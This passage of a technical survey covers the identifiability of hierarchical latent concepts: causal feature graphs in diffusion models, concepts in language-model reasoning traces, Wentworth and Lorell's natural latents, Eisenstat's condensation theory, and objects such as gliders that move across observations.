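Kong and colleagues tested the selection approach on two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Following the 2024 work on discrete concepts, they assumed that the network's activity at noisier steps represents more abstract concepts, because noise hides the details. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activity with a few active features, at each of three noise levels and used a standard causal discovery algorithm to link features across levels.

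In one resulting graph, a feature from the noisiest step covers a cat's whole face, one from the middle step covers the centre of the face, and two from the least noisy step cover the eyes and mouth. Strengthening the whole-face feature changes the entire face and fur pattern, while strengthening the eye feature changes only the eyes.

Larger tests showed the same pattern. The most active feature influenced 53% of the image area at the noisiest step, 30% at the middle step and 27% at the least noisy one. The researchers also switched off the most active feature while generating images from 10,000 captions. On one measure, the similarity to the original images was 0.903 when they did this at the noisiest step and 0.999 at the least noisy one.

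The features also helped remove nudity from generated images. On a set of prompts designed to produce nudity, the detection rate fell from 98.7% to 0.66%, with little change in the quality of ordinary images. The method had the lowest detection rate on two of four benchmarks.

These experiments show that the features control the images and that noisier steps involve larger structures. They don't test the direction of the arrows, because the usual kind of hierarchy also predicts that a change to a whole face affects more of the image than a change to an eye.

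### Concepts in text

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies selection models to the written reasoning of language models. Each latent variable is a discrete choice of either a skill, such as substituting an expression into an equation, or a route, such as which earlier result to use next. The paper proves that the distribution of the text determines these variables at every level, up to the names of their states.

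The theorem has eight conditions, several of which are discrete versions of those above. Each latent variable needs a pure cue in the text, which is a word or symbol that is connected only to that variable and has more possible values than the variable has states. A rank test on tables of probabilities can then detect the latent variable as a bottleneck. Different states must also have visibly different consequences. When a writer solves $2(x+3)=14$, for example, the next line shows whether they chose to divide or to expand.

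Two other conditions settle cases that the data do not determine. "No-Twins" forbids two latent variables with exactly the same neighbours, and "Maximality" requires splitting latent variables as far as the other conditions allow. If two yes-or-no variables have the same neighbours, they therefore count as one variable with four states in the theorem. This convention avoids the problem of the three possible grids.

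Even under these conditions, the data must cover enough cases. If worked solutions show a model only one way to solve each problem, each skill always appears with the same other skills, and the model cannot learn to separate them. Kong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own solutions and is rewarded for correct ones, can supply the missing combinations of skills. This works only if the model sometimes produces these combinations and they succeed more often than the alternatives.

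### Whether data or the analyst supply the simplest graph

Kong and colleagues justify their sparsity condition by causal minimality, the principle that the true model is the simplest causal model that explains the data. For the six tests, this principle favours $V$ and $N$, with 8 arrows, over $G$ and $D$, with 12.

The data provide part of the evidence. If $G$ and $D$ were the real causes, their effects on test 1 would have to be in exactly the same proportion as their effects on test 4, and likewise for tests 2 and 5. Randomly chosen parameters would almost never satisfy this. If the scores had not satisfied these rank constraints, the simpler graph could not have fit them with any parameters.

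But such proportions can arise by design. Tests 1 and 4 might be two versions of the same exam, written to measure the same mixture of abilities. $G$ and $D$ could then be the real causes, and the method would still return $V$ and $N$. Faithfulness assumptions exclude this case in advance. The simplest model also fits the mixtures in the previous section perfectly but has the wrong tree.

Which model is simpler also depends on whether one counts parameters, edges or states. The hierarchical binary quartet has fewer parameters than the flat four-state star that reproduces its distribution, but it has five edges instead of four. Similarly, the selection model of a bicycle needs fewer arrows than a model with arrows between all the parts. A model with a single high-level variable that records the position of every part would also need few arrows, but that variable would need many more states.

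The theorem in *Beyond the Black Box* builds the preference for simplicity into its assumptions by considering only rival models in which no concept has more parents than its counterpart in the true model. It does not rule out denser rivals, which may fit the images equally well. Nobody knows the true number of parents, so in practice the researchers choose how sparse to make the features. They report that the graph for the cat's face is too dense to interpret when the features are not sparse enough, and leaves out too much to explain the face when they are too sparse.

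Kong and colleagues respond that nobody can directly check assumptions about an unobserved process. They consider sparsity plausible because most concepts seem to arise from a few causes, and they see the meaningful hierarchies in their experiments as further support. They accept that the assumption may not always hold, but cite work on approximate identifiability as a reason to hope that small violations do little harm.

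The experiments are good evidence that sparse features are useful for controlling an image generator, but weaker evidence that the concepts behind the photographs form a sparse graph. The researchers judged the graphs partly by how interpretable they were, and people find sparse graphs easier to interpret whether or not they are accurate.

Interventions on the process that produced the data could provide better evidence. Suppose a vocabulary course raises the scores on tests 1, 3, 4 and 6 but not on 2 and 5, and an arithmetic course raises those on 2, 3, 5 and 6 but not on 1 and 4. Each course changes only one variable if the variables are $V$ and $N$, but has to change both by exactly matching amounts if they are $G$ and $D$. A course that raised all six scores in the proportions expected from $G$ alone would instead favour $G$ and $D$. Steering an image generator does not provide such evidence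 about the photographs it was trained on, because it changes the generator and not the process that produced the photographs.

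## Latent variables that any equally predictive model must contain

The theorems so far identify a latent variable only among models of a certain class, such as binary trees or graphs with enough pure children. Someone who rejects these restrictions can explain the six test scores by $G$ and $D$ instead of $V$ and $N$ and predict them equally well. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which of a model's latent variables must also appear in any other model that makes the same predictions. They hope to use the answer to translate between different minds, such as those of people and AI systems.

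In this setting, two learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, each of which may consist of many measurements. Each learner explains the dependence between the observations with a latent variable, but their latent variables may differ. Alice wants a guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, just as the leaves of a star graph are independent given its centre. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the observations are rolls of a die and $\Lambda$ is the die's unknown bias.

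A variable $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy if one can compute it from either observation alone, so that $\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ with probability 1. For example, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are small patches from a picture of a red bicycle, either patch is enough to tell that the bicycle is red.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it is both a mediator, which must contain at least everything the observations share, and a redundant variable, which can contain at most what each observation reveals on its own. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium, since a thermometer gives the same reading in either region and the molecules in the two regions are otherwise nearly independent.

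For an exact example, let $Q$, $U$ and $V$ be independent fair coin tosses, with $X_1=(Q,U)$ and $X_2=(Q,V)$. Then $Q$ is a natural latent. The pair $(Q,U)$ is also a mediator, but it is not redundant because $X_2$ contains no information about $U$.

### Every mediator determines every redundant variable

Suppose $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is redundant. For discrete variables, a short calculation proves that $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Fix a value $\lambda$ of the mediator and a value $v$ of the redundant variable. Then

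$$P(\Lambda'=v\mid\lambda)=P\big(f_1(X_1)=v,\;f_2(X_2)=v\mid\lambda\big)=P\big(f_1(X_1)=v\mid\lambda\big)\,P\big(f_2(X_2)=v\mid\lambda\big)=P(\Lambda'=v\mid\lambda)^2.$$

The second equality uses mediation, and the other two use the fact that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both equal $\Lambda'$. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so for each $\lambda$, one value of $\Lambda'$ has probability 1.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. This is the guarantee Alice wanted. If Bob's latent variable is natural too, then by the same argument Alice's determines Bob's. Each variable then determines the other, so natural latents are unique up to relabelling of their values.

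The result also applies to a learner without explicit latent variables. Suppose a program reads $X_1$, stores a summary $S$ and predicts $X_2$ from $S$ alone. If its predictions are as good as predictions from all of $X_1$, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $S$. $S$ is therefore a mediator and must determine any natural latent. But $S$ may contain much more, and the natural latent need not be a separate part of $S$ or easy to compute from it.

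### Why only natural latents are safe

Bob can use $X_1$ itself as a latent variable. Given its own value, $X_1$ is constant and therefore independent of everything, so it is a mediator. Bob could equally use $X_2$. The choice of $X_1$ appeared earlier in the Gaussian star with two leaves, where one solution made the latent variable a copy of leaf 1.

If Alice's latent variable is a function of every mediator, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, which makes it redundant. This gives Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem, which states that a mediator is a function of every other mediator if and only if it is a natural latent. The theorem must assume that Alice's variable is a mediator, because a constant is a function of any variable but explains nothing.

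### Approximate natural latents and a coin

Both conditions usually hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ left after learning $X$. It is 1 bit if $Y$ is a fair coin flip independent of $X$, and 0 if $X$ determines $Y$. The conditional mutual information $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$ is the average amount $X_2$ reveals about $X_1$ to someone who already knows $\Lambda$. It is 0 exactly when $\Lambda$ is a mediator.

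*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of the approximate theorem using these quantities. The uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ consists of a part that $X_1$ would resolve and a part that it would not, so

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1).$$

What $\Lambda'$ reveals about $X_1$ is at most what $X_2$ reveals, plus whatever information $\Lambda'$ contains beyond $X_2$. Therefore

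$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with two batches of 1000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. Let $\Lambda'$ be the median of the first batch, meaning the side that came up more often. The first batch determines $\Lambda'$ exactly, and the second leaves an uncertainty of 0.058 bits. This uncertainty comes almost entirely from nearly fair coins. A batch of 1000 flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53, which has a probability of 6%.

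Wentworth and Lorell's general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to $0+0+0.058=0.058$ bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, and someone who knows the bias can guess the median correctly about 99% of the time.

The median is not a natural latent because it is far from being a mediator. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, but the median shows only that most flips were heads. The exact bias is a mediator, but no finite number of flips determines all its decimal places.

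A weaker form of redundancy handles such cases better. It requires only that each observation alone reveal as much about the latent variable as both together. Variables that satisfy both this condition and mediation are called stochastic natural latents. By this standard, the bias has an error of about half a bit. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* explains that a second batch of equal size halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information however long the batches are. With 1000 flips each, the batches share about 3.9 bits, so the error is about an eighth of the shared information.

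Stochastic natural latents are not strictly unique. In the three-coin example, one could combine $Q$ with the toss of a fourth, unobserved coin. Neither observation reveals anything about that coin, so the combination is still a stochastic natural latent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that the extra randomness can be discarded in the exact case, but its proof for the approximate case contains an error.

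Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for two discrete observations, whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, some function of the observations satisfies the stricter conditions with a total error at most 1771 times as large. Contributors have since reduced this factor to 96 and shown that it cannot be below 1.948. With a factor of 96, the bound is useful when errors are thousandths of a bit, but not when they are half a bit.

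### Two kinds of uniqueness

In one star model, the latent variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of three leaves copies it with probability 0.9. Among stars with a two-state latent variable, the distribution of the leaves determines this model except for the names of the two states. The theorems on trees provide this kind of uniqueness.

But $Z$ is not a function of every mediator. Bob can use the pair $(X_1,X_2)$ as his mediator. Given this pair, only $X_3$ is random, so the three leaves are independent. This is the star with $2^{m-1}$ latent states discussed earlier under identifiability, here with $m=3$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree, $Z$ shares their value with probability 0.988. If they disagree, $Z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, 0.258 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about $Z$ remain.

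Alice would do no better with another latent variable, because these leaves have no natural latent. All eight patterns of leaf values are possible, so if a function of leaf 1 always equals a function of leaf 2, both functions must be constant. The leaves of an evolutionary tree also have no natural latent if every state can change into every other along each edge. The data can determine such a tree and its transition matrices even though no ancestor's state has to appear in every equally predictive model.

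Psychologists have long called a version of this problem factor indeterminacy. *Extended Tetrad Analysis in Factor Modelling* (2022) notes that the latent factors may not have unique values even when we know how strongly they influence each observed variable.

Adding leaves directly to $Z$ can make it approximately natural. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now two groups of 25 leaves, and each leaf copies $Z$ with probability 0.9. Either group then determines $Z$ to within about a millionth of a bit. As in the earlier Gaussian star, descendants further from $Z$ help less. If the leaves in each group descend from a single intermediate ancestor that copied $Z$ with probability 0.9, at least 0.469 bits of uncertainty about $Z$ remain after observing either group alone. Every ancestor deep in a fully branching tree has this problem, because each of its branches begins with a single edge.

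### Exact natural latents are rare

The joint probabilities of two discrete observations can be written in a table with a row for each value of $X_1$ and a column for each value of $X_2$. An exact natural latent exists if and only if reordering the rows and columns can split the table into blocks, with zeros outside the blocks and $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent within each block. The latent is then the block label. In the three-coin example, there are two blocks, one for each value of $Q$.

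Information theorists studied this structure long before Wentworth and Lorell. In 1973, Gács and Körner considered the largest variable that one can compute from either of two observations. According to *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015), such a variable exists for every pair of observations and is unique up to relabelling, though it may be constant. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) states the exact conditions for a natural latent, under another name. Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to compare the latent variables of different learners.

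A little noise is enough to merge the blocks. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh flip replaces the copy. All four combinations of values are possible, so only a constant is redundant, although $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share 0.955 bits of information, compared with 1 bit without the noise.

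With more noise, one has to choose between mediation and redundancy. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are fair coin flips that disagree 10% of the time. Let $W$ be a hidden coin flip that each of them copies with the same independent error rate, which must be 5.3%. By a result of Wyner's from 1975, $W$ carries the least information about the observations that an exact mediator can. The errors in bits are:

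| Latent variable | Mediation error | Redundancy error for $X_1$ | Redundancy error for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ itself | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| The hidden coin $W$ | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

Wentworth and Lorell prove their theorems with error terms because they accept that the interesting cases are usually approximate. The smallest possible errors depend on the observations. For two Gaussian observations with correlation $\rho$, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that every exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits for at least one of them, even by the weaker standard. At $\rho=0.8$, this lower bound is 0.424 bits, more than half of the 0.737 bits that the observations share. It falls to 0.258 bits if 0.05 bits of the dependence are left unexplained.

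As the correlation approaches 1, the minimum error for an exact mediator approaches half a bit, but the shared information grows without limit, reaching about 4.5 bits at $\rho=0.999$. Approximate natural latents are therefore most useful when the observations share a lot of information.

### Agreement on how to divide the observations

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data into the same $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the three-coin example, two of the four recorded values are copies of $Q$. If both copies go into $X_1$, and $U$ and $V$ go into $X_2$, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and the only natural latent is a constant. The same data therefore have different natural latents under different divisions, which matters when trying to arrange these latents in levels.

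Wentworth and Lorell usually think of $X_1$ and $X_2$ as separated in space or time. Two learners in the same physical world could plausibly agree on such a division, and it works well for a gas. It is less clear how learners would agree on a division of survey questions.

The size of the parts also matters. A single roll gives little evidence about a die's bias, but 500 rolls give a lot. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping 1000 rolls into two halves, since their error bound is poor when the rolls are treated as 1000 separate observations. Grouping helps only if each part contains enough evidence about the latent variable.

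### Agreement on predictions

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to predict exactly the same distribution. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that this requirement is hard to relax. Suppose $X_1$ is a random million-bit message and $X_2$ is the output of a communication channel. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the message, and Bob is almost certain that it outputs unrelated random bits. Each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$.

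The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, is the average number of bits of evidence that data from one provide against the other. Here it is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet the whole message is a natural latent for Alice and a constant is a natural latent for Bob, each with errors of about a billionth of a bit, so their latent variables differ by a million bits.

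One reply is that Alice and Bob should have different concepts, because they disagree about whether the output will match the message. A single transmission would almost certainly convince one of them to adopt the other's theory. Wentworth and Lorell agree that the two distributions are intuitively very different. They still see a problem, because 50 bits of evidence, a small update for a learner who deals with millions of bits, can completely change which latent variables are natural.

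Wentworth and Lorell propose resampling as a partial repair. For each observation, one draws a new value from its distribution given all the other observations, and the new values together serve as the latent variable. In the example, Alice's and Bob's resampled variables still differ by about a million bits in how much information they give about the observations. But on average, Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value implies about the message and the output. Wentworth and Lorell prove a general bound of this kind, which gets worse as the number of observations grows. Learners trained on different finite samples will rarely predict exactly the same distribution, so this weaker guarantee is the one relevant to them.

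## Hierarchies of concepts on which different learners must agree

Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are single variables that all the observations share. A hierarchy also has latent variables that only some observations share. For example, the topic of a newspaper article affects every sentence in it, but the subject of one paragraph affects only the sentences in that paragraph. Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation extends the guarantee of agreement to such hierarchies.

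*Condensation & Relevance* (Demski, 2026) explains that condensation sorts information into separate pieces, so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them. Compression, by contrast, aims to store information in as few bits as possible, and one usually has to unpack a compressed file before reading any part of it. Eisenstat's main result is that two learners who sort the same data well enough will have corresponding pieces.

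### Scoring a hierarchy

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the observations. For each non-empty set $S$ of observations, a model may have one latent variable $Y_S$ that contributes to exactly the observations in $S$. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) calls $S$ the scope of $Y_S$. Latent variables with larger scopes are higher in the hierarchy. Most possible scopes usually have no latent variable. The latent variables whose scopes contain observation $i$ must together determine $X_i$ exactly, so random noise in a single observation also counts as a latent variable, whose scope contains only that observation.

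Suppose someone asks about a set $A$ of observations. To answer, one retrieves every latent variable whose scope overlaps $A$. The conditioned score is the number of bits this takes:

$$\chi(A)=\sum_{S\cap A\neq\varnothing}H(Y_S\mid Y_{\supsetneq S}).$$

Here $Y_{\supsetneq S}$ stands for all latent variables whose scopes contain $S$ and at least one more observation. Any such scope also overlaps $A$, so one has to retrieve these variables anyway and can use them to shorten the description of $Y_S$.

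The score is at least $H(X_A)$, the entropy of the observations $X_A$. The retrieved variables determine $X_A$, so their joint entropy is at least $H(X_A)$. This joint entropy is the sum of the entropies of each variable given all the previous ones, ordered from large scopes to small. The score conditions each variable on fewer others, so it is at least as large as the joint entropy.

In Kirchner's example, a coin flip chooses between the topics "animals" and "tools". Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" for animals, or "hammer" or "saw" for tools, with equal probability. One bit records the topic, and each word needs one more bit to record which of the topic's two words it is. The table compares four ways to store this information:

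| Question about | Lower bound | Topic has scope {1,2,3} | Topic has scope {2,3} | Each word stored whole | All four bits have scope {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Only the first arrangement reaches the lower bound for every question. If the scope of the topic leaves out word 1, one has to store that word whole, and answering a question about words 1 and 2 means retrieving the topic twice. If the scopes are too large, answering a question about one word means also retrieving details about the others.

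### Points in nested clusters

Consider 36 points in a plane, divided into two groups of two clusters each, with nine points in each cluster. We know which points belong together but not where they are. Each group lies in one of 16 large squares, each cluster in one of 16 smaller squares inside its group's square, and each point in one of 16 cells inside its cluster's square. All choices are random, so each takes 4 bits to record, and the whole data set takes $2\times4+4\times4+36\times4=168$ bits.

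A hierarchical model has a latent variable for each group's square, each cluster's square and each point's cell. A sequence model predicts each point from all earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words. In terms of condensation, each point is then a latent variable that contributes to itself and to all later points. A third kind of model draws one random vector and turns it into all 36 points at once, as many image generators do with pixels. The scope of this vector is the whole data set. The scores in bits are:

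| Question about | Lower bound | Hierarchy | Sequence model | Single vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 12 | 12 | 12 | 168 |
| Last point | 12 | 12 | 168 | 168 |
| First cluster | 44 | 44 | 44 | 168 |
| Last cluster | 44 | 44 | 168 | 168 |
| All points | 168 | 168 | 168 | 168 |

All three models describe the same distribution, and we cannot tell them apart from the bottom row. The sequence model does badly on questions about late points because it stores each cluster's location in the cluster's first point, where it is mixed with that point's own details and with everything that came before.

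The hierarchy would no longer be perfect if the clusters were clouds of points rather than squares. Nine points locate the centre of a Gaussian cloud three times as precisely as one point does, which adds about 1.6 bits per coordinate. If the latent variable records the centre that precisely, a question about one point retrieves information that the point does not contain. One point can reveal even less about a property that the clouds share. Suppose all four clouds are round, all are stretched along one diagonal, or all are stretched along the other. Recording this shared shape takes $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits, and a single point reveals almost nothing about it.

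### When a perfect condensation exists

A condensation is perfect if its score equals the lower bound for every set $A$. To see when this is possible, write $Y_{\langle A\rangle}$ for all the latent variables one retrieves for $A$. Since they determine $X_A$, the excess over the lower bound splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$\chi(A)-H(X_A)=\Big[\sum_{S\cap A\neq\varnothing}H(Y_S\mid Y_{\supsetneq S})-H(Y_{\langle A\rangle})\Big]+H(Y_{\langle A\rangle}\mid X_A).$$

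The first part measures dependence among the latent variables that the hierarchy does not explain. The second is the uncertainty about the retrieved variables that remains once the observations in $A$ are known. Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold:

- One can compute each latent variable from any single observation in its scope.
- Given the latent variables above it, each latent variable is independent of all others except those below it. "Above" means that the scope is strictly larger and contains the variable's own, and "below" means the reverse.

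The first condition is redundancy applied to each scope separately, which is very restrictive. The leaves of an evolutionary tree usually fail it for the same reason they have no natural latent, so they have no perfect condensation unless they are independent.

### What two perfect condensations share

Two perfect condensations need not contain the same latent variables. In the three-word example, two learners might both record the topic but differ in what else they record about word 1. One might record whether it is the first or second word of its topic's pair, and the other whether it belongs to the pair "cat" and "saw" or the pair "dog" and "hammer". Given the topic, either bit identifies the word, so both learners have perfect scores. But the two bits are statistically independent, so knowing one bit alone doesn't help predict the other.

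The two bits become equivalent once each is combined with the topic. Eisenstat's theorem generalizes this to any two perfect condensations $Y$ and $Z$ of the same observations. For every scope $S$, the variables $Y_{\supseteq S}$ and $Z_{\supseteq S}$ determine each other. A concept in this theory is therefore a latent variable together with all the latent variables above it.

The proof applies the argument for natural latents repeatedly. If $i$ and $j$ are two observations in the scope of a variable $Y_S$, then $Y_S$ is a function of $X_i$, which is a function of the $Z$-variables whose scopes contain $i$. Likewise, $Y_S$ is a function of the $Z$-variables whose scopes contain $j$. These two families are independent given the variables they share, so the shared variables, whose scopes contain both $i$ and $j$, act as a mediator and must determine $Y_S$. Repeating this step for the rest of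 $S$ shows that $Y_S$ is a function of only the $Z$-variables whose scopes contain all of $S$.

Natural latents are the special case with a single shared variable. If $\Lambda$ is a natural latent of the observations, give it the full scope and let each $X_i$ be its own latent variable with scope $\{i\}$. The score is then

$$\chi(A)=H(\Lambda)+\sum_{i\in A}H(X_i\mid\Lambda)=H(\Lambda)+H(X_A\mid\Lambda)=H(X_A),$$

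where the second equality uses mediation and the third uses redundancy. No scope is larger than the full one, so the theorem says that two natural latents determine each other. If both conditions hold only to within $\varepsilon$ bits, the score exceeds the lower bound by at most $2\varepsilon$.

In a perfect condensation, the latent variables that contribute to at least two observations in any chosen group together form a mediator for that group. One can still compute this combination if any one observation in the group is missing, but one observation alone may not be enough. For two points from one cluster and a third from its sister cluster, the combination includes the first cluster's square, which the third point does not reveal. Natural latents in the strict sense appear only where the chosen observations share no lower-level structure.

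### What survives approximation

Let $F$ and $G$ be two families of $Z$-variables that are closed upwards, meaning that each contains everything above its members. The inequality for approximate natural latents then gives

$$H(Y_S\mid Z_{F\cap G})\le I(Z_F;Z_G\mid Z_{F\cap G})+H(Y_S\mid Z_F)+H(Y_S\mid Z_G).$$

Each repetition of the step in the proof adds an error for imperfect independence and another for imperfect recovery. If the scope is large and single observations are noisy, the total error is so large that the bound is useless. In the earlier example, 50 leaves each copy a fair coin flip with probability 0.9. The errors from single leaves add up to more than 23 bits, although the coin has an entropy of only 1 bit.

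Eisenstat's general objectivity theorem avoids this by allowing groups of observations in place of single ones. Any 25 of the 50 leaves determine the coin almost exactly. If $Z_T$ is another learner's variable and $T$ includes at most 25 of the leaves, then at least 25 leaves lie outside $T$. One can use those leaves as a group to show that $Z_T$ is not needed to recover the coin, with an error of about a millionth of a bit plus a term for imperfect independence. Repeating this for every such variable shows that the coin is almost a function of the other learner's variables whose scopes cover more than half of the leaves.

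The approximate theorem allows the other learner to store the information at a slightly different place in the hierarchy. Larger groups make recovery more accurate but exclude fewer of the other learner's variables. The theorem holds for any choice of groups, so its usefulness depends on whether some choice keeps both the errors and the remaining set of variables small.

### Almost perfect condensation

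In 2026, Eisenstat proposed conditions under which such a choice exists. A condensation is almost perfect if it has a limited number of latent variables, any group of more than $m$ observations in a variable's scope nearly determines that variable, and any two upward-closed families are nearly independent given the variables they share. Low conditioned scores imply the last two conditions, but an almost perfect condensation can still have a poor score for questions about only a few observations.

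In one of Eisenstat's examples, each observation is the sum of one roll of each of two loaded dice. Someone draws ten dice from a bag that contains several kinds and rolls every pair 100 times. This gives 4,500 observations, and each die contributes to 900 of them. A single sum gives little information about how a die is loaded, so no perfect condensation can use the kinds of the dice as latent variables. Several hundred sums are enough to identify a die's kind almost with certainty, so the kinds, together with a variable for the remaining randomness in each sum, can form an almost perfect condensation.

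Two almost perfect condensations match best if they are also well-separated: apart from scopes with a single observation, for any two scopes, at least one contains more than $m$ observations that the other lacks. In the example, two dice share 100 observations and each contributes to 800 that the other does not, so one can learn about either die from observations that the other does not affect.

According to Eisenstat, if two almost perfect condensations of the same data are both well-separated, their latent variables match one to one, and the variables in each pair determine each other in the approximate sense above. If only one is well-separated, each of its variables corresponds to a set of variables in the other. If neither is, each variable in one is still nearly a function of a few variables in the other.

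Eisenstat described these results informally, without fully stating or proving them. Other researchers have since written out the argument for two particular hierarchies, using the lengths of computer programs instead of entropies. They suspect that a one-to-one match requires a further assumption. Eisenstat considers the dice example artificial and is looking for more natural ones.

### A random walk with many hierarchies

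The one-to-one match can fail even in simple data. Suppose a walker starts at 0 and at each moment moves one step left or right with equal probability. The observations are the positions $X_1,\dots,X_{1000}$. Given the position at one moment, the path before it is independent of the path after it.

We can build a hierarchy by choosing a cut point, say 500, and making the latent variable for the whole walk a copy of $X_{500}$. We then cut each half again, for instance at 250 and 750, and continue until every interval contains a single moment. The scope of each latent variable is the interval it cuts. The independence condition for a perfect condensation holds exactly, because once the walk's values at the cut points above an interval are known, the path inside the interval is independent of the path outside.

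This works for any choice of cut points. Eight positions already allow 429 different trees, and the walk gives no reason to prefer one. The uniqueness theorem for latent trees does not apply because it requires each variable to be independent of the rest of the tree given its neighbours, but the position at a cut point can depend on two earlier cut points, one on each side.

Suppose a second learner cuts the walk first at 400, then cuts the right-hand part at 600, the interval from 401 to 600 at 480, and the interval from 481 to 600 at 520. None of these variables corresponds to the first learner's top variable, $X_{500}$, but together they reveal a lot about it:

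| Known variables of the second learner | Uncertainty about $X_{500}$ in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| $X_{400}$ | 4.4 |
| $X_{400}$, $X_{600}$ | 3.9 |
| $X_{400}$, $X_{600}$, $X_{480}$ | 3.1 |
| $X_{400}$, $X_{600}$, $X_{480}$, $X_{520}$ | 2.7 |

With all four variables, the typical error in estimating $X_{500}$ is about 3 steps, compared with 22 steps with none of them. More generally, Eisenstat expects each variable of one tree to be determined fairly well by variables of another tree at a similar or higher level, and sometimes a slightly lower one. The learners can therefore translate their large-scale descriptions of the walk into each other, although the parts of their hierarchies don't match one to one. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best possible result for a random walk and which other hierarchies it applies to.

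### Scenes and magnets without separate scales

Visual scenes present a similar difficulty. Suppose the observations are the pixel colours in a picture of a tree, one latent variable describes the tree's approximate position and outline, and another describes the shape of a branch. To show that one can recover the outline without another learner's description of the branch, one has to estimate the outline from pixels outside the branch. This is easy if the branch is a twig. But a large limb may be a third of the tree, and without its pixels one cannot estimate the outline even approximately. The two variables then lack the separation that a one-to-one match requires.

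Counting pixels is also a poor way to measure how much they reveal. A hundred neighbouring pixels give less information about a tree's outline than a hundred pixels spread across it. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a geometric rule. The rule could require, for example, that every point in the scope lie within some distance of an observed pixel. The objectivity theorem still applies, but someone has to choose the rule, and two learners who choose differently may not get the same hierarchy.

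The hardest test Eisenstat proposes is the Ising model near its critical temperature. In this model of a magnet, each point on a grid has a spin that points up or down and tends to point the same way as its neighbours. At the critical temperature, large regions of up-spins contain islands of down-spins, which contain smaller islands of up-spins, and so on, with no gap in size between large structures and small ones.

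Physicists study such systems by renormalization. They replace each small block of spins with a single variable, such as the block's majority spin, and then summarize blocks of these new variables. Different block sizes and summary rules give different hierarchies. Nobody has yet shown what the objectivity theorem implies about how two such hierarchies are related.

### Concepts that move between observations

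In all these hierarchies, a latent variable contributes to the same observations every time. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, points out that many familiar objects do not, such as the glider in Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. If the observations are the individual cells, the glider is a function of different observations at different times.

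Ruthenis raises the problem for theories of abstraction in general, and a calculation shows how it affects condensation. Suppose a grid of 100 by 100 cells, joined at opposite edges, contains one glider in a known orientation but at a random position. Recording the position takes 13.3 bits. Since the glider could be anywhere, the position contributes to every cell and must have the full scope. Answering a question about one cell then requires 13.3 bits, although a single cell has an entropy of only 0.006 bits. Storing each cell separately reduces this to 0.006 bits, but a question about the whole grid then requires 62 bits instead of 13.3. Neither arrangement scores well on both questions, although "a glider at this position" is a clear description.

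Ruthenis gives many other examples. Two dogs have different numbers of cells. A news article, a video and an eyewitness can convey the same event through entirely different data. The light receptors in an eye connect to new objects whenever the head turns. In these examples the structure changes from one sample to the next, whereas structure learning usually assumes many samples from a fixed structure.

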